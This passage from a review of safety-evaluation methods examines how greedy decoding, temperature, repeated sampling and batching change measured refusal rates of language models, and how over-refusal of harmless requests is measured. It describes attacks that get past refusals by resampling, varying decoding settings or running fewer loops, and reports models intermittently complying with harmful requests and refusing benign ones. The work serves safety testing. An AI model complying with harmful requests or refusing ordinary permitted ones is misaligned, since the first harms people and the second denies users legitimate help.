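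Broadwater reports a related number, the "perfect-prompt fraction": the share of prompts with no observed failure. After ten samples per prompt, about 85% of Model A's prompts would look perfect, although only 80% are. Further sampling would lower the figure, so it depends on the number of samples as well as the model.

### Stability is not safety

The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changes at least once across repeated runs. With two possible labels and k independent runs, its expected value is the average over prompts of

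$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

Over ten runs, the flip rate is 13.0% for Model A and 9.8% for Model B. Like any-of-k, the flip rate can rise but not fall as runs are added. Model A has a flip rate of 8.2% over five runs and 17.6% over twenty, so flip rates from tests with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports both the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in k trials and the share that it passes every time. The flip rate is also the gap between these two rates, with answering a prompt counted as a pass. Model A answers 14.8% of the prompts at least once in ten samples and 1.7% all ten times. The difference is the 13.0% of prompts on which it gives mixed responses.

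Larsen's Safety Stability Index measures how lopsided the labels are for a single prompt. A judge labels each of N responses REFUSE, PARTIAL or COMPLY, and the index is the largest of the three counts divided by N:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

The index is 1 if every response gets the same label and 1/3 if the responses split evenly among the three labels. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which with 20 responses means that fewer than 16 share a label.

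These measures show whether a model behaves consistently, which matters to someone who has to reproduce a test result, but not whether it behaves safely. A prompt that the model refuses 18 times out of 20 has an index of 0.9, and so does one that it answers 18 times out of 20. A model that complied with every harmful request would have a flip rate of zero and a perfect index of 1.

Two details of the index can affect what it measures. The middle label, PARTIAL, adds flips because a change from REFUSE to PARTIAL counts as one. When Larsen merged PARTIAL with REFUSE, the average flip rate across four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The main version of the index also pools five runs at each of four temperatures. If a model always refused a prompt at the three lower temperatures and always answered it at the highest, the index would be 15/20 = 0.75, and the prompt would count as unstable even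 though the model was consistent at each temperature.

The table gives each measure for the two invented models, with the question that it suits. The index is an average over prompts.

| Measure | Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy non-refusal rate | On how many prompts is the greedy answer a non-refusal? | 5% | 10% |
| Mean non-refusal rate | How often does one ordinary request get an answer? | 6% | 9.5% |
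| Any-of-10 rate | On how many prompts do ten tries get an answer? | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| Share with p ≥ 0.5 | How many prompts does the model usually answer? | 5% | 10% |
| Share with p > 0 | How many prompts can fail at all? | 20% | 15% |
| Flip rate, ten runs | On how many prompts does the label change? | 13.0% | 9.8% |
| Safety Stability Index, ten runs | How strongly do repeated labels agree? | 0.98 | 0.985 |

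### Choosing k

Any-of-k never falls as k grows, so an evaluator can make almost any model look bad by drawing enough samples. A prompt with p = 0.01 has a 98% chance of producing at least one non-refusal in 392 samples. This objection is serious because published comparisons have gone wrong in this way.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined one such comparison on a Llama 2 chat model. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their attack, generation exploitation, and 31% for a rival attack called GCG. Generation exploitation varies the decoding settings, while GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. For each prompt, generation exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got only one response per prompt, so the comparison could not show which attack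 was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would have been fairer to let GCG try 392 of the strings it generates during its 500 optimisation steps.

The problem is how to choose k, and the solution is to base it on a stated use. For someone who asks once, k = 1. For someone who presses "regenerate" twice, k = 3, where Model A's rate is 9.1% and Model B's is 11.3%. Someone who automates the requests might make thousands, as far as the price and the provider's limits allow. Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider may notice and filter a stream of very similar prompts, so it may block some of the requests an attacker could afford.

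The right score also depends on the kind of harm. If a thousand people each ask for an insulting note, the damage grows with the number of notes, so the mean is the right guide. If they ask for something that is dangerous as soon as one person has it and can pass it on, their requests work like a thousand tries by one person. An evaluator could then reasonably set k to the number of times all users together are likely to send the request. A very large k requires extrapolation, because nobody will draw that many samples for every prompt.

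The value of k has to be the same for every model and attack in the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend comparing any new attack that gets many tries with plain repetition of the original request. Otherwise, readers may credit the attack with success that came from the extra tries. Reporting the rate at several values of k, including k = 1, lets readers choose the value that fits their case and see whether the ranking of two models changes with k.

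### The same measures for harmless requests

A model that refuses every prompt has an any-of-k rate of 0% for every k, so sampling more answers to harmful prompts doesn't reveal that it also refuses harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should always evaluate safety and over-refusal together, and this applies to both greedy and sampled scores.

For a benign prompt the unwanted outcome is a refusal, so the evaluator uses the probability of refusing, 1 − p. The greedy score can again be too high or too low. Howard and colleagues tested seven models on the safe questions in *XSTest* and the harmless half of JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones. Gemma-4-E4B answered 71.0% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests under greedy decoding but 76.6% on average when sampled at a temperature of 2, so its greedy score overstated how often users would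 meet an unnecessary refusal at that temperature.

By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B answered 94.4% of the safe *XSTest* questions with greedy decoding and 82.8% when sampled. Howard and colleagues count incoherent outputs as failures to answer, but these made up at most 7.2% of the outputs for any model and set of prompts. At least four points of the 11.6-point drop must therefore be refusals that the greedy test did not show.

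Testing both harmful and harmless prompts also shows whether a safety method makes a model refuse more harmless requests. For Gemma-4-E4B on JailbreakBench at a temperature of 2, refusal-gated decoding raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 94.1% to 96.8% compared with ordinary sampling. But it also preserved greedy refusals of harmless requests, which sampling would sometimes have turned into answers, so the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 76.6% to 68.5%. An evaluator who tested only harmful prompts would have missed this drop of 8.1 points.

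Retrying makes refusals less protective on harmful prompts but less of an obstacle on harmless ones. Suppose that a model never refuses 80 of 100 harmless prompts, refuses 15 of them one time in ten, and refuses 5 of them nine times in ten. The mean refusal rate is 6%, the mirror image of Model A. A user who is willing to try ten times fails only if all ten answers are refusals, so a suitable measure for this user is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses all ten times, which is 1.7%. The any-of-10 refusal rate, the share refused at least once in ten tries, is 14.8%. It better suits a company whose software sends the same harmless request ten times a day and breaks whenever the model declines.

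## What repeated sampling has found

Real models also show the gap between a modest average and the larger number of prompts they answer some of the time. Howard and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they collected greedy and sampled answers to the same prompts and had the same judges label both. They tested seven models that anyone can download: three from Alibaba's Qwen family, three from Google's Gemma 4 family, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The largest has 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

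The study's 2,650 prompts came from JailbreakBench (200), XSTest (450) and WildJailbreak (2,000). The WildJailbreak prompts it used state the request plainly, without disguising it as an attacker might. The datasets label 1,300 prompts as harmful and 1,350 as benign. Each model gave one greedy answer to every prompt, then ten sampled answers at each of the temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2.

### Greedy refusals that sampling overturns

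Howard and colleagues took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers per prompt. At temperature 1, between 3.15% and 17.16% of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. At temperature 2, the range was 14.50% to 38.17%.

| Model | Prompts refused under greedy decoding | Of these, benign | Any-of-10 rate, T = 1 | Any-of-10 rate, T = 2 |
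|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,107 | 88 | 17.16% | 25.11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,280 | 145 | 10.86% | 20.55% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,275 | 123 | 14.20% | 28.39% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1,313 | 228 | 10.51% | 20.34% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1,310 | 183 | 16.87% | 38.17% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1,117 | 87 | 6.80% | 14.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,110 | 89 | 3.15% | 15.59% |

These percentages are not rates of harmful help, because non-refusals can be harmless and some of the prompts are benign. The numbers of benign prompts in the table were calculated from the refusal rates that Howard and colleagues report for each dataset. Benign prompts account for 943 of the 8,512 greedy refusals, about one in nine.

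There are too few benign prompts to explain the results at T = 2. Gemma-4-E4B gave at least one non-refusal on about 500 of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. Even if these included all 183 benign ones, about 317 would be harmful, or 28% of the harmful prompts it had refused. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 4% for Gemma-4-E2B and minimums between 4% and 28% for the other models.

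At T = 1 the evidence is weaker. For four of the seven models, including Llama, the benign prompts could account for every overturned refusal. They could not account for all of the overturned refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which must have answered at least 102 harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding, or 10% of them.

The non-refusals were also concentrated in a minority of prompts. At T = 1, 4.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples on the harmful prompts it had refused were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had the same 4.3% chance, ten samples would include at least one non-refusal on about 36% of the prompts. The actual figure was at most 19%, even if all the overturned refusals were on harmful prompts. The affected prompts therefore averaged at least 2.3 non-refusals in ten samples, and the model refused most of the other prompts all ten times.

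Fewer greedy refusals change when the model samples one answer instead of many. On average, 91.9% of greedy refusals were still coherent refusals in a single sample at T = 2, and 96.8% were at T = 1. The T = 2 figures ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench. The remaining 8.1% in the T = 2 average includes incoherent text as well as non-refusals.

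Refusal-gated decoding is a check that sampling causes most of these reversals. It returns the greedy answer when it recognises that answer as a refusal, and samples otherwise. With the same models, prompts and judges, it cut the any-of-10 rate at T = 2 to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The remaining reversals came mostly from refusals with unusual openings, which the method failed to recognise, so it sampled instead.

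Few chatbots run at a temperature of 2, so the experiment's results at T = 1 are a better guide to ordinary use. Howard and colleagues stopped every answer at 128 tokens, so they would have missed any later refusal. They also used different truncation settings for different models, so the table does not give a reliable ranking of the models.

The samples may also be less informative than the same number of independent samples. Each of the ten passes over the prompts used one random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws. On WildJailbreak at T = 2, the share of greedy refusals that Gemma-4-E4B preserved had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points across passes. If the 967 answers in a pass were independent, the standard deviation could be no more than about 1.1 points. Answers from the same pass therefore seem to have tended to refuse or comply together, perhaps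 because a shared seed gave different prompts similar random draws. The average over ten passes still has a standard error of only about 1.6 points, which is small compared with the 13.7% of refusals that the model lost.

### Why the average changes less

Over a whole benchmark, the refusals that sampling adds partly offset the ones it removes. Across all 1,300 harmful prompts, sampling at T = 2 lowered the refusal rate by 0.9 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B, 1.2 for Gemma-4-E2B, and between 2.3 and 2.7 for Qwen3.5-9B, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. The rate fell more for Gemma-4-E4B (5.9 points) and Qwen3.8-27B (8.7 points).

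For Qwen2.5-7B, new refusals partly offset the lost ones. The model refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts under greedy decoding. In an average pass at T = 2, it refused about 943 of those 1,019, a loss of 76, but it also refused about 41 of the 281 prompts that it had answered under greedy decoding. The total therefore fell by only 35 refusals, or 2.7% of the prompts.

The largest fall in refusal rate was Qwen3.8-27B's on the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, from 88.3% to 78.7%. However, up to 7.2% of its sampled answers to WildJailbreak prompts were incoherent, so the share of coherent non-refusals may have risen by only about 2.4 percentage points.

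If a model refuses nearly everything, a fall of a few percentage points in its refusal rate can still mean a large relative increase in other responses. On the harmful half of JailbreakBench, Llama refused 92.0% of requests under greedy decoding and 86.3% when sampled at T = 2. The share of responses that were not coherent refusals rose from 8.0% to 13.7%, an increase of about 70%. Whether this is a small change depends on how serious the requests are and how many people send them.

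Howard and colleagues also checked whether sampling produced harmful answers to prompts that each model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, a change that a refusal test would not detect. At T = 2, the judges labelled between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples harmful, depending on the model. For these prompts, when the greedy answer was harmless, the sampled answers usually were too.

### How often the label changes

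Larsen measured how consistently a model behaves, rather than how often its greedy refusals change under sampling. He tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on 876 harmful prompts, 491 from AdvBench (a widely used list of harmful requests) and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 answers as REFUSE, PARTIAL or COMPLY.

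In the October 2026 version of the study, the average flip rate over five runs rose from 7.8% of prompts at T = 0 to 13.9% at T = 0.3, 16.8% at T = 0.7 and 19.4% at T = 1. Not all of the 19.4% is due to sampling, because the flips at T = 0 come from rounding differences and inconsistent judging. The increase varied by model. Llama's flip rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 12.0% to 17.6% at T = 0.3 and hardly changed at higher temperatures.

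A higher flip rate did not mean more compliance. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, where it made up 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that high-temperature answers may have been too incoherent to help with the request, which is plausible because the test used no truncation. But even when every answer is coherent, sampling can raise the flip rate while lowering compliance, because the model may sometimes refuse a prompt that it always answers under greedy decoding.

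Over all 20 runs, the average flip rate of 24.9% falls to 17.8% if PARTIAL counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The 11.4% figure is the most relevant to serious failures because it counts only prompts that a model fully complied with in some runs but not others.

Larsen also reports that 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or 13%, had at least one fully compliant answer in 20 runs. If this count and the 11.4% above use the same labels, about 400 of these combinations were mixed and about 54 complied every time.

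For the 454 combinations, Larsen estimates that a user would need a median of two attempts to get a compliant answer, which means that half of the combinations produced one in at least half of their runs. A greedy test would probably catch many of these. Intermittent failures with much lower rates are the hardest to find. With only 20 runs per prompt, many prompts with a failure rate of one in a hundred would show no failures.

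Larsen found that prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70 depending on the model, and interprets this as models giving inconsistent answers to borderline requests. Part of the correlation comes from the measure itself, because most prompts get mainly refusals and each compliant answer to one of those prompts lowers its stability index.

Copyright requests were unstable far more often than requests involving hacking, misinformation or self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keywords and found 112 that asked for protected text or similar material. Of these, 89.3% were unstable by the Safety Stability Index, and 45.9% of the answers complied. Only 22% of 118 hacking prompts, 20% of 30 misinformation prompts and none of 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. Larsen explains that models answer inconsistently where the boundary of harm is unclear,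 and a request for a few lines from a song is far less clear-cut than a request for help with self-harm.

These category figures are rough. The first three percentages imply about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total Larsen reports for any model is about 125. Larsen also does not specify which model and judge the breakdown comes from. Even so, the contrast between copyright and the other topics is too large to come from a few miscounted prompts. A benchmark without copyright requests would probably have a much lower flip rate, and the remaining flips would be more informative about dangerous requests.

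### Three samples and a hundred samples

Broadwater drew more answers per prompt than Howard and colleagues or Larsen did, but used far fewer prompts. The 90 prompts, five for each of 18 risk categories, came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised around risks named in regulations and company policies. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Broadwater drew 100 answers per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8. An answer counted as a failure if it was harmful, incoherent or not an explicit refusal of a harmful request.

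The average failure rate barely changed with temperature for GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma. For GPT-OSS, it fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8. Much of that fall probably has little to do with refusals. Incoherent text accounted for all but 1.7 points of the rate at T = 0, so at least three points of the fall must have come from fewer incoherent answers.

The choice of prompts affected the failure rate much more than the temperature did. In a preliminary test on a separate set of prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose from about 5.5% at T = 0 to 7.6% at T = 1. On the 90 prompts of the main test, the rate was 19.5% at T = 0.

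Broadwater mainly argues that taking more samples exposes risks that a test with few samples misses. In a version of the benchmark with three answers per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989, so they looked about equally safe. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma's failure rate was 19.5% and GPT-OSS's was 7.8%.

The number of samples cannot explain this gap. Both tests used the same 90 prompts at T = 0, so if Gemma fails 19.5% of the time, it should also fail in about 19.5% of answers when it gives three per prompt.

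The scores can be checked against the labels. The benchmark gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for a non-refusal and nothing for a harmful or incoherent answer. In the 100-sample test, 80.50% of Gemma's answers were safe, 14.14% were non-refusals and 5.36% were harmful. These rates give a score of

$$0.8050 \times 1 + 0.1414 \times 0.5 + 0.0536 \times 0 \approx 0.876$$

rather than 0.978. The same calculation for GPT-OSS gives 0.924 rather than 0.989.

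Chance does not plausibly explain the difference between Gemma's results in the two tests. Its score of 0.978 in the shallow test means that at most 12 of the 270 answers were failures, even if every failure was a non-refusal that still earned half a point. A failure rate of 19.5% would have produced about 53. Something other than the number of samples must have differed between the tests, such as how the answers were judged or how the scores were combined.

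GPT-OSS is still ahead after this check, and the gap between 0.876 and 0.924 is much larger than the gap between 0.978 and 0.989. But a consistently scored shallow test would also have shown this difference, at least approximately. Broadwater also reports a lower perfect-prompt fraction for every model in the 100-sample test, as expected with more samples.

### Earlier tests and simulated figures

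Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that the average toxicity score was higher for sampled answers than for greedy ones. They tested Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, using a classifier that gives the probability that an answer is toxic. For one request, they plotted the scores of 1,024 sampled answers next to the score of the greedy answer. The sampled average was higher for all three models.

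That comparison covers a single request, and on any one prompt the sampled answers can differ from the greedy answer in either direction. For all 100 requests, Scholten and colleagues plotted upper confidence bounds on the chance of a toxic answer. Such a bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the samples. It stays above zero even when no sample is toxic, so a positive bound alongside a non-toxic greedy answer does not by itself show that sampling found any toxic answers. The models are also small and old by current standards.

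The same study also tested unlearning, in which developers try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. One test used a version of Llama 2 that developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but its sampled answers were sometimes correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%.

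On another unlearning benchmark, which asks about fictitious authors, two of the methods had sampled averages that matched the greedy score. Individual answers still varied considerably, and some revealed much more than the average. The same pattern appears in the refusal tests, where a greedy score can match the average but does not show the spread around it. Scholten and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and the spread, and combine them in a score that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average.

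Researchers had also begun to study the question outside safety. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) evaluated several models on seven common benchmarks to see how much their answers vary and how model size and alignment training affect the variation. It includes best-of-N results, which score a model by the best of its N answers. This works like the any-of-k rate, except that a rare success is desirable.

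*Stochastic CHAOS* reports the most striking differences. For seven models, it compares the share of attack prompts that produce a harmful answer under greedy decoding with the share that produce at least one in eight samples. The share rises from 3% to 28% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 6% to 32% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and from 60% to 75% for the older Phi-2. Joshi and colleagues conclude that greedy tests miss more of the risk as models become more capable.

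These figures should not count as measurements, because the table's caption describes the pattern as one found "in our simulations", and the caption of an earlier table on reasoning refers to "simulated values". The account of DeepSeek is also inconsistent. In the table, it has the lowest greedy risk of the seven models, but the discussion of the risk curves describes broad regions where both its greedy and repeated-sampling risk are high.

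The conclusion about more capable models would be doubtful even if the numbers were real. It rests on an index that divides the gap between the greedy and eight-sample rates by the eight-sample rate. The index rises from 0.20 for Phi-2 to 0.89 for DeepSeek, but the gap stays between 25 and 27 percentage points for the last five models, from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek. For those models, the index rises because the greedy rate falls, not because sampling uncovers more prompts.

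In their risk curves, Joshi and colleagues also treat one random sample as equivalent to a greedy answer, although a 2% risk under random sampling becomes either 0% or 100% under greedy decoding. For repeated samples they use the standard any-of-k formula, which cannot show how common risky prompts are in real models.

### Where the studies agree

Howard and colleagues and Larsen both found that models answer some harmful prompts only part of the time, and one greedy answer per prompt cannot show which ones. Larsen's finding is for full compliance, with the ambiguous middle label set aside. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Howard and colleagues' result is for prompts that the models had refused under greedy decoding, while Larsen's prompts include ones that the model had complied with.

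Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because a count of residual non-refusals can only rise from zero. The size of the rise is the useful finding. In Howard and colleagues' test, ten samples at T = 1 overturned about 3% of Llama's greedy refusals but 17% of Qwen2.5-7B's. The two models' greedy refusal rates on the harmful prompts were almost the same, at 78.5% and 78.4%, so those rates did not reveal the difference.

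The average does not have to move in one direction, and in these studies it often changes little. On harmful prompts, it moved by less than three percentage points for five of Howard and colleagues' seven models, even at T = 2. It was nearly flat across temperatures for three of Broadwater's four models, and Larsen found the least full compliance at the highest temperature tested. The clearest exception is Gemma-4-E4B, whose refusal rate fell by 5.9 points.

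This is less certain for the largest commercial models. Larsen tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and left open whether the results extend to larger or closed ones. Howard and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion. The only closed model in these comparisons is GPT-4o, which Broadwater tested. Its average failure rate was stable between T = 0 and T = 0.8, but a stable average doesn't rule out intermittent refusals. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by only 2.7 points at T = 2, while ten samples overturned a quarter of its greedy refusals.

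## Choosing the decoding settings

The tests described so far ran at temperatures from 0 to 2, with or without truncation. These settings affect the results, so an evaluator has to decide what a score is for before choosing them. Greedy decoding suits comparisons with earlier greedy results. The deployed product's settings suit forecasts of what its users will get. A temperature above the deployed one can serve as a stress test, which finds weak refusals but does not predict how often users will get past them.

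### Greedy decoding for comparisons

To compare a new model with published HarmBench scores, an evaluator needs one greedy answer per prompt, because Mazeika and colleagues scored models that way. For SORRY-Bench, the evaluator needs one answer per prompt sampled at T = 0.7, the setting Xie and colleagues used for most models. With any other settings, the evaluator can't tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models and how much comes from the settings.

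Greedy labels are also highly repeatable. Larsen compared the label of a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B with the majority label of five runs at the same temperature. The two matched 98.7% of the time at T = 0, 92.8% at T = 0.7 and 90.3% at T = 1. He recommends a single answer per prompt for greedy tests. His comparison does not test whether a greedy answer reliably predicts the label from a chatbot that samples at T = 0.7.

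New safety studies still rely on greedy decoding. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (October 2026) tested models that pass their internal state through the same block of weights several times. Each pass is a loop, and whoever runs the model can choose fewer loops to save computing power. The main tests used one greedy answer to each of 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave harmful help on 3.8% of the harmful requests with its full four loops and on 20.5% with two.

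Azizi and colleagues then repeated the test on two of the models, sampling at T = 0.7 with three random seeds. With two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave harmful help 21.0% of the time, almost the same as in the greedy test. With four loops, its rate was 6.8%, up from 3.8% in the greedy test, so the two-loop rate was about three times the four-loop rate. The main finding holds, but the greedy test made the relative increase look larger because its four-loop rate was lower.

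With a single loop, the rate of harmful help was 62.2% under greedy decoding and 33.2% under sampling. Azizi and colleagues call their greedy results conservative because the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests was even smaller under sampling. That description fits the difference in refusal rates, but not the rate of harmful help at one loop, which was higher under greedy decoding. A sampled check is worth adding to a greedy study because the evaluator can't tell in advance whether sampling will make the results look better or worse.

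### The deployed settings for expected behaviour

To estimate how often users get an answer, an evaluator should sample with the settings that the product uses. Temperature is only one of them. Developers often publish recommended settings with a downloadable model, and Howard and colleagues list these for the models they tested:

| Model | Top-p | Top-k | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 20 | repetition, 1.05 |
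| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8 | 20 | presence, 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.95 | 20 | none listed |
| Gemma 4 (all three) | 0.95 | 64 | none listed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | none | none listed |

The two penalties discourage repetition by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This happens before a token is chosen, so the penalties can change a greedy answer too.

Two tests at the same temperature can therefore measure different things. Howard and colleagues sampled from Qwen2.5-7B with the truncation in the table, while Larsen turned truncation off. A top-p threshold of 0.8 removes every alternative to a token with at least that probability, so an evaluator who leaves out truncation could report non-refusals that users of the default settings would rarely or never see.

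Leaving options unset can also cause problems. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute called its judge model without specifying a temperature, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0. If the same thing happened with the model under test, an evaluator who assumed greedy decoding would be reporting a single random sample. The safest course is to set every option explicitly and record any that the provider chooses.

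The system prompt, the length limit and whether the model reasons before answering also belong in the test. Settings that look purely technical belong there too, as the loop experiment shows. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its accuracy on school mathematics problems with two loops instead of four, so a company that checked only the quality of the answers might accept two loops to save compute without noticing that the model refused less often.

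Testing models at their deployed settings compares products, so a difference in refusal rates may come from the settings as much as from the models. The results also go out of date when a company changes a setting. If customers can choose the temperature, there is no single deployed temperature, and the evaluator needs results at several values in the permitted range.

### Why temperature zero still varies

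*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that many routine procedures, including benchmark runs and tests of software updates, assume that a prompt and a decoding rule fully determine the answer. Larsen checked this by running each of his 876 prompts five times at temperature zero. Llama-3.1-8B gave identical text all five times for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17.6%.

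The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but they can still decide a near tie between two tokens.

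The order of the additions changes with the batch size, because the software chooses a fast way to split them up for each size. Thinking Machines reject, for ordinary text generation, the common explanation that the order changes because a graphics processor does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. They show that a processor repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

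Software is batch-invariant if its answer to a request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a random seed controls the random draws used in sampling, while rounding differences need a separate remedy. An evaluator who wants to reproduce a sampled test exactly therefore needs both a fixed seed and batch-invariant software.

A greedy answer can change in a small batch and stay the same in a larger one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a greedy test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight copies of the prompt, the text first differed from the answer given alone at the 58th token. In batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128 prompts, it matched that answer. Because the test used only one prompt, it does not show how often batching changes a greedy answer.

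Most changes in a response's wording don't change its label. In Larsen's greedy runs, Qwen2.5-7B's responses varied in wording for 722 prompts, and the label changed for 72 of them (10%). Some of those label changes came from the judge, which occasionally labeled identical responses differently.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measured the effect of batching on refusals directly. With three small models and greedy decoding, 0.51% of the automatically scored labels on safety prompts changed with the batch conditions. A reviewer then read 63 of these apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the rest were still refusals, worded differently. The corrected estimate was about 0.16%.

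A larger test covered 15 models, whose rates ranged from zero to 2.39%. The models whose text changed most often tended to have the most label changes, so an evaluator can screen a model without a judge by running some prompts twice under different batch conditions and comparing the texts. In this test, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so batching did not make the models less safe overall. In a separate experiment in which different users' requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards the unsafe answer, although the overall refusal rate did not shift detectably.

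Kadadekar also reran 55 cases in which the label had appeared to change. The label changed again in 22 of them with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and in none with its batch-invariant mode. This is good evidence that batching caused these changes, but the 55 cases were chosen because they were sensitive, so they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

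Reasoning models may vary more, because a near tie anywhere in a long chain of reasoning can send it in a different direction before the answer begins. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports how much accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics contest, varied in a common low-precision number format. At a batch size of 32, the standard deviation was 12.6 percentage points for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and results on mathematics may not apply to refusals. Still, the figure of one label in 600 may not hold for a model that reasons at length before it refuses.

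A developer who wants to know whether a model update changed any greedy refusals should use batch-invariant software, because otherwise rounding will cause some of the changes. Someone predicting how a live service will behave should instead test it under the service's own batch conditions, as Kadadekar recommends. For a score averaged over hundreds of prompts, a change in one label out of 600 is usually too small to matter.

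### When a model does not accept a temperature

Some providers no longer let users choose greedy decoding. Tamba reports that Anthropic has withdrawn the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects any request with a temperature of zero. The study left the setting out for Kimi and noted that the model's answers would vary from run to run.

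A rejected request returns an error message, which is neither a refusal nor a non-refusal. If the testing software stores the error as an empty answer, the judge could label that answer and distort the score, so the evaluator should check for errors before labelling.

Evaluators can sometimes get a greedy answer in other ways. If the service accepts a top-k setting, k = 1 leaves only the most likely token, whatever the temperature. Tamba used this method with judge models, and one or two of seven borderline verdicts still changed between runs. If the service rejects a temperature of zero but accepts a small positive one, the result is nearly greedy except where the top tokens are almost equally likely. At T = 0.1, sampling would pick a token with probability 0.1 over one with probability 0.9 about once in 3.5 billion draws, but it would pick a token with probability 0.48 over one with probability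 0.52 about 31% of the time. For a model with downloadable weights, the evaluator can run a copy and choose the settings freely.

If none of this is possible, the evaluator can still sample repeatedly at the provider's default settings. These samples estimate the non-refusal probability for users of that interface, which is the more useful quantity for a forecast. However, the results can't be compared with greedy benchmarks, even by taking a majority vote over the samples, because the greedy answer can be in the minority, as in the earlier split-wording example.

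If a model's temperature setting is hidden, a report should state that the temperature was left at the provider's default, and give the model version, the interface and the test dates. The provider can change a hidden setting without announcing it, and the dates at least let readers consider whether a change happened between two tests. Calling the result a "temperature 1" score would be a guess, even if the provider used that default in the past.

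### High temperature and broken text

At a higher temperature, an evaluator needs fewer samples to find an unlikely refusal. In the first section's example of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, sampling picks the less likely token 1.2% of the time at T = 0.5 and 25% of the time at T = 2. To have a 95% chance of seeing that token at least once, an evaluator needs about 245 samples at the lower temperature and 11 at the higher one.

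The stress test is useful for choosing which prompts to examine further at the deployed temperature. Neither its rates nor its ranking of models applies to ordinary use. Ten samples at T = 1 overturned a smaller share of greedy refusals for Llama-3.1-8B than for Gemma-4-12B, but at T = 2 they overturned a slightly larger share.

A high temperature can also turn answers into nonsense. Howard and colleagues first sampled from Llama-3.1-8B with its default truncation, drawing ten answers to each of 2,650 prompts at each temperature. An automatic check classified 70.5% of the answers as broken text at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.

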